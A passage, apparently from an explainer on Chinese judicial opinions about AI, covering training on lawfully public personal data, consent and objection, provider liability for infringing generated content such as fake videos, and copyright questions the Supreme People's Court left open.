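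The opinions also generally allow developers to train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, if the person has not expressly objected. Developers need consent, as the law requires, where the processing would significantly affect that person's rights and interests. Relying on objections puts much of the burden on individuals, who can hardly object to training they don't know about. If a provider receives proper notice that its service is generating content that infringes someone's personality rights, such as a fake video, it must act promptly or may have to pay for the resulting harm.

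Two of the questions Wang asked in 2018 are still open: who owns the copyright in a machine's poems or paintings, and whether a developer infringes copyright by storing protected works to train a system. The Supreme People's Court found so much disagreement on whether AI output can have copyright at all, and on unauthorised training, that it left both issues for later cases.
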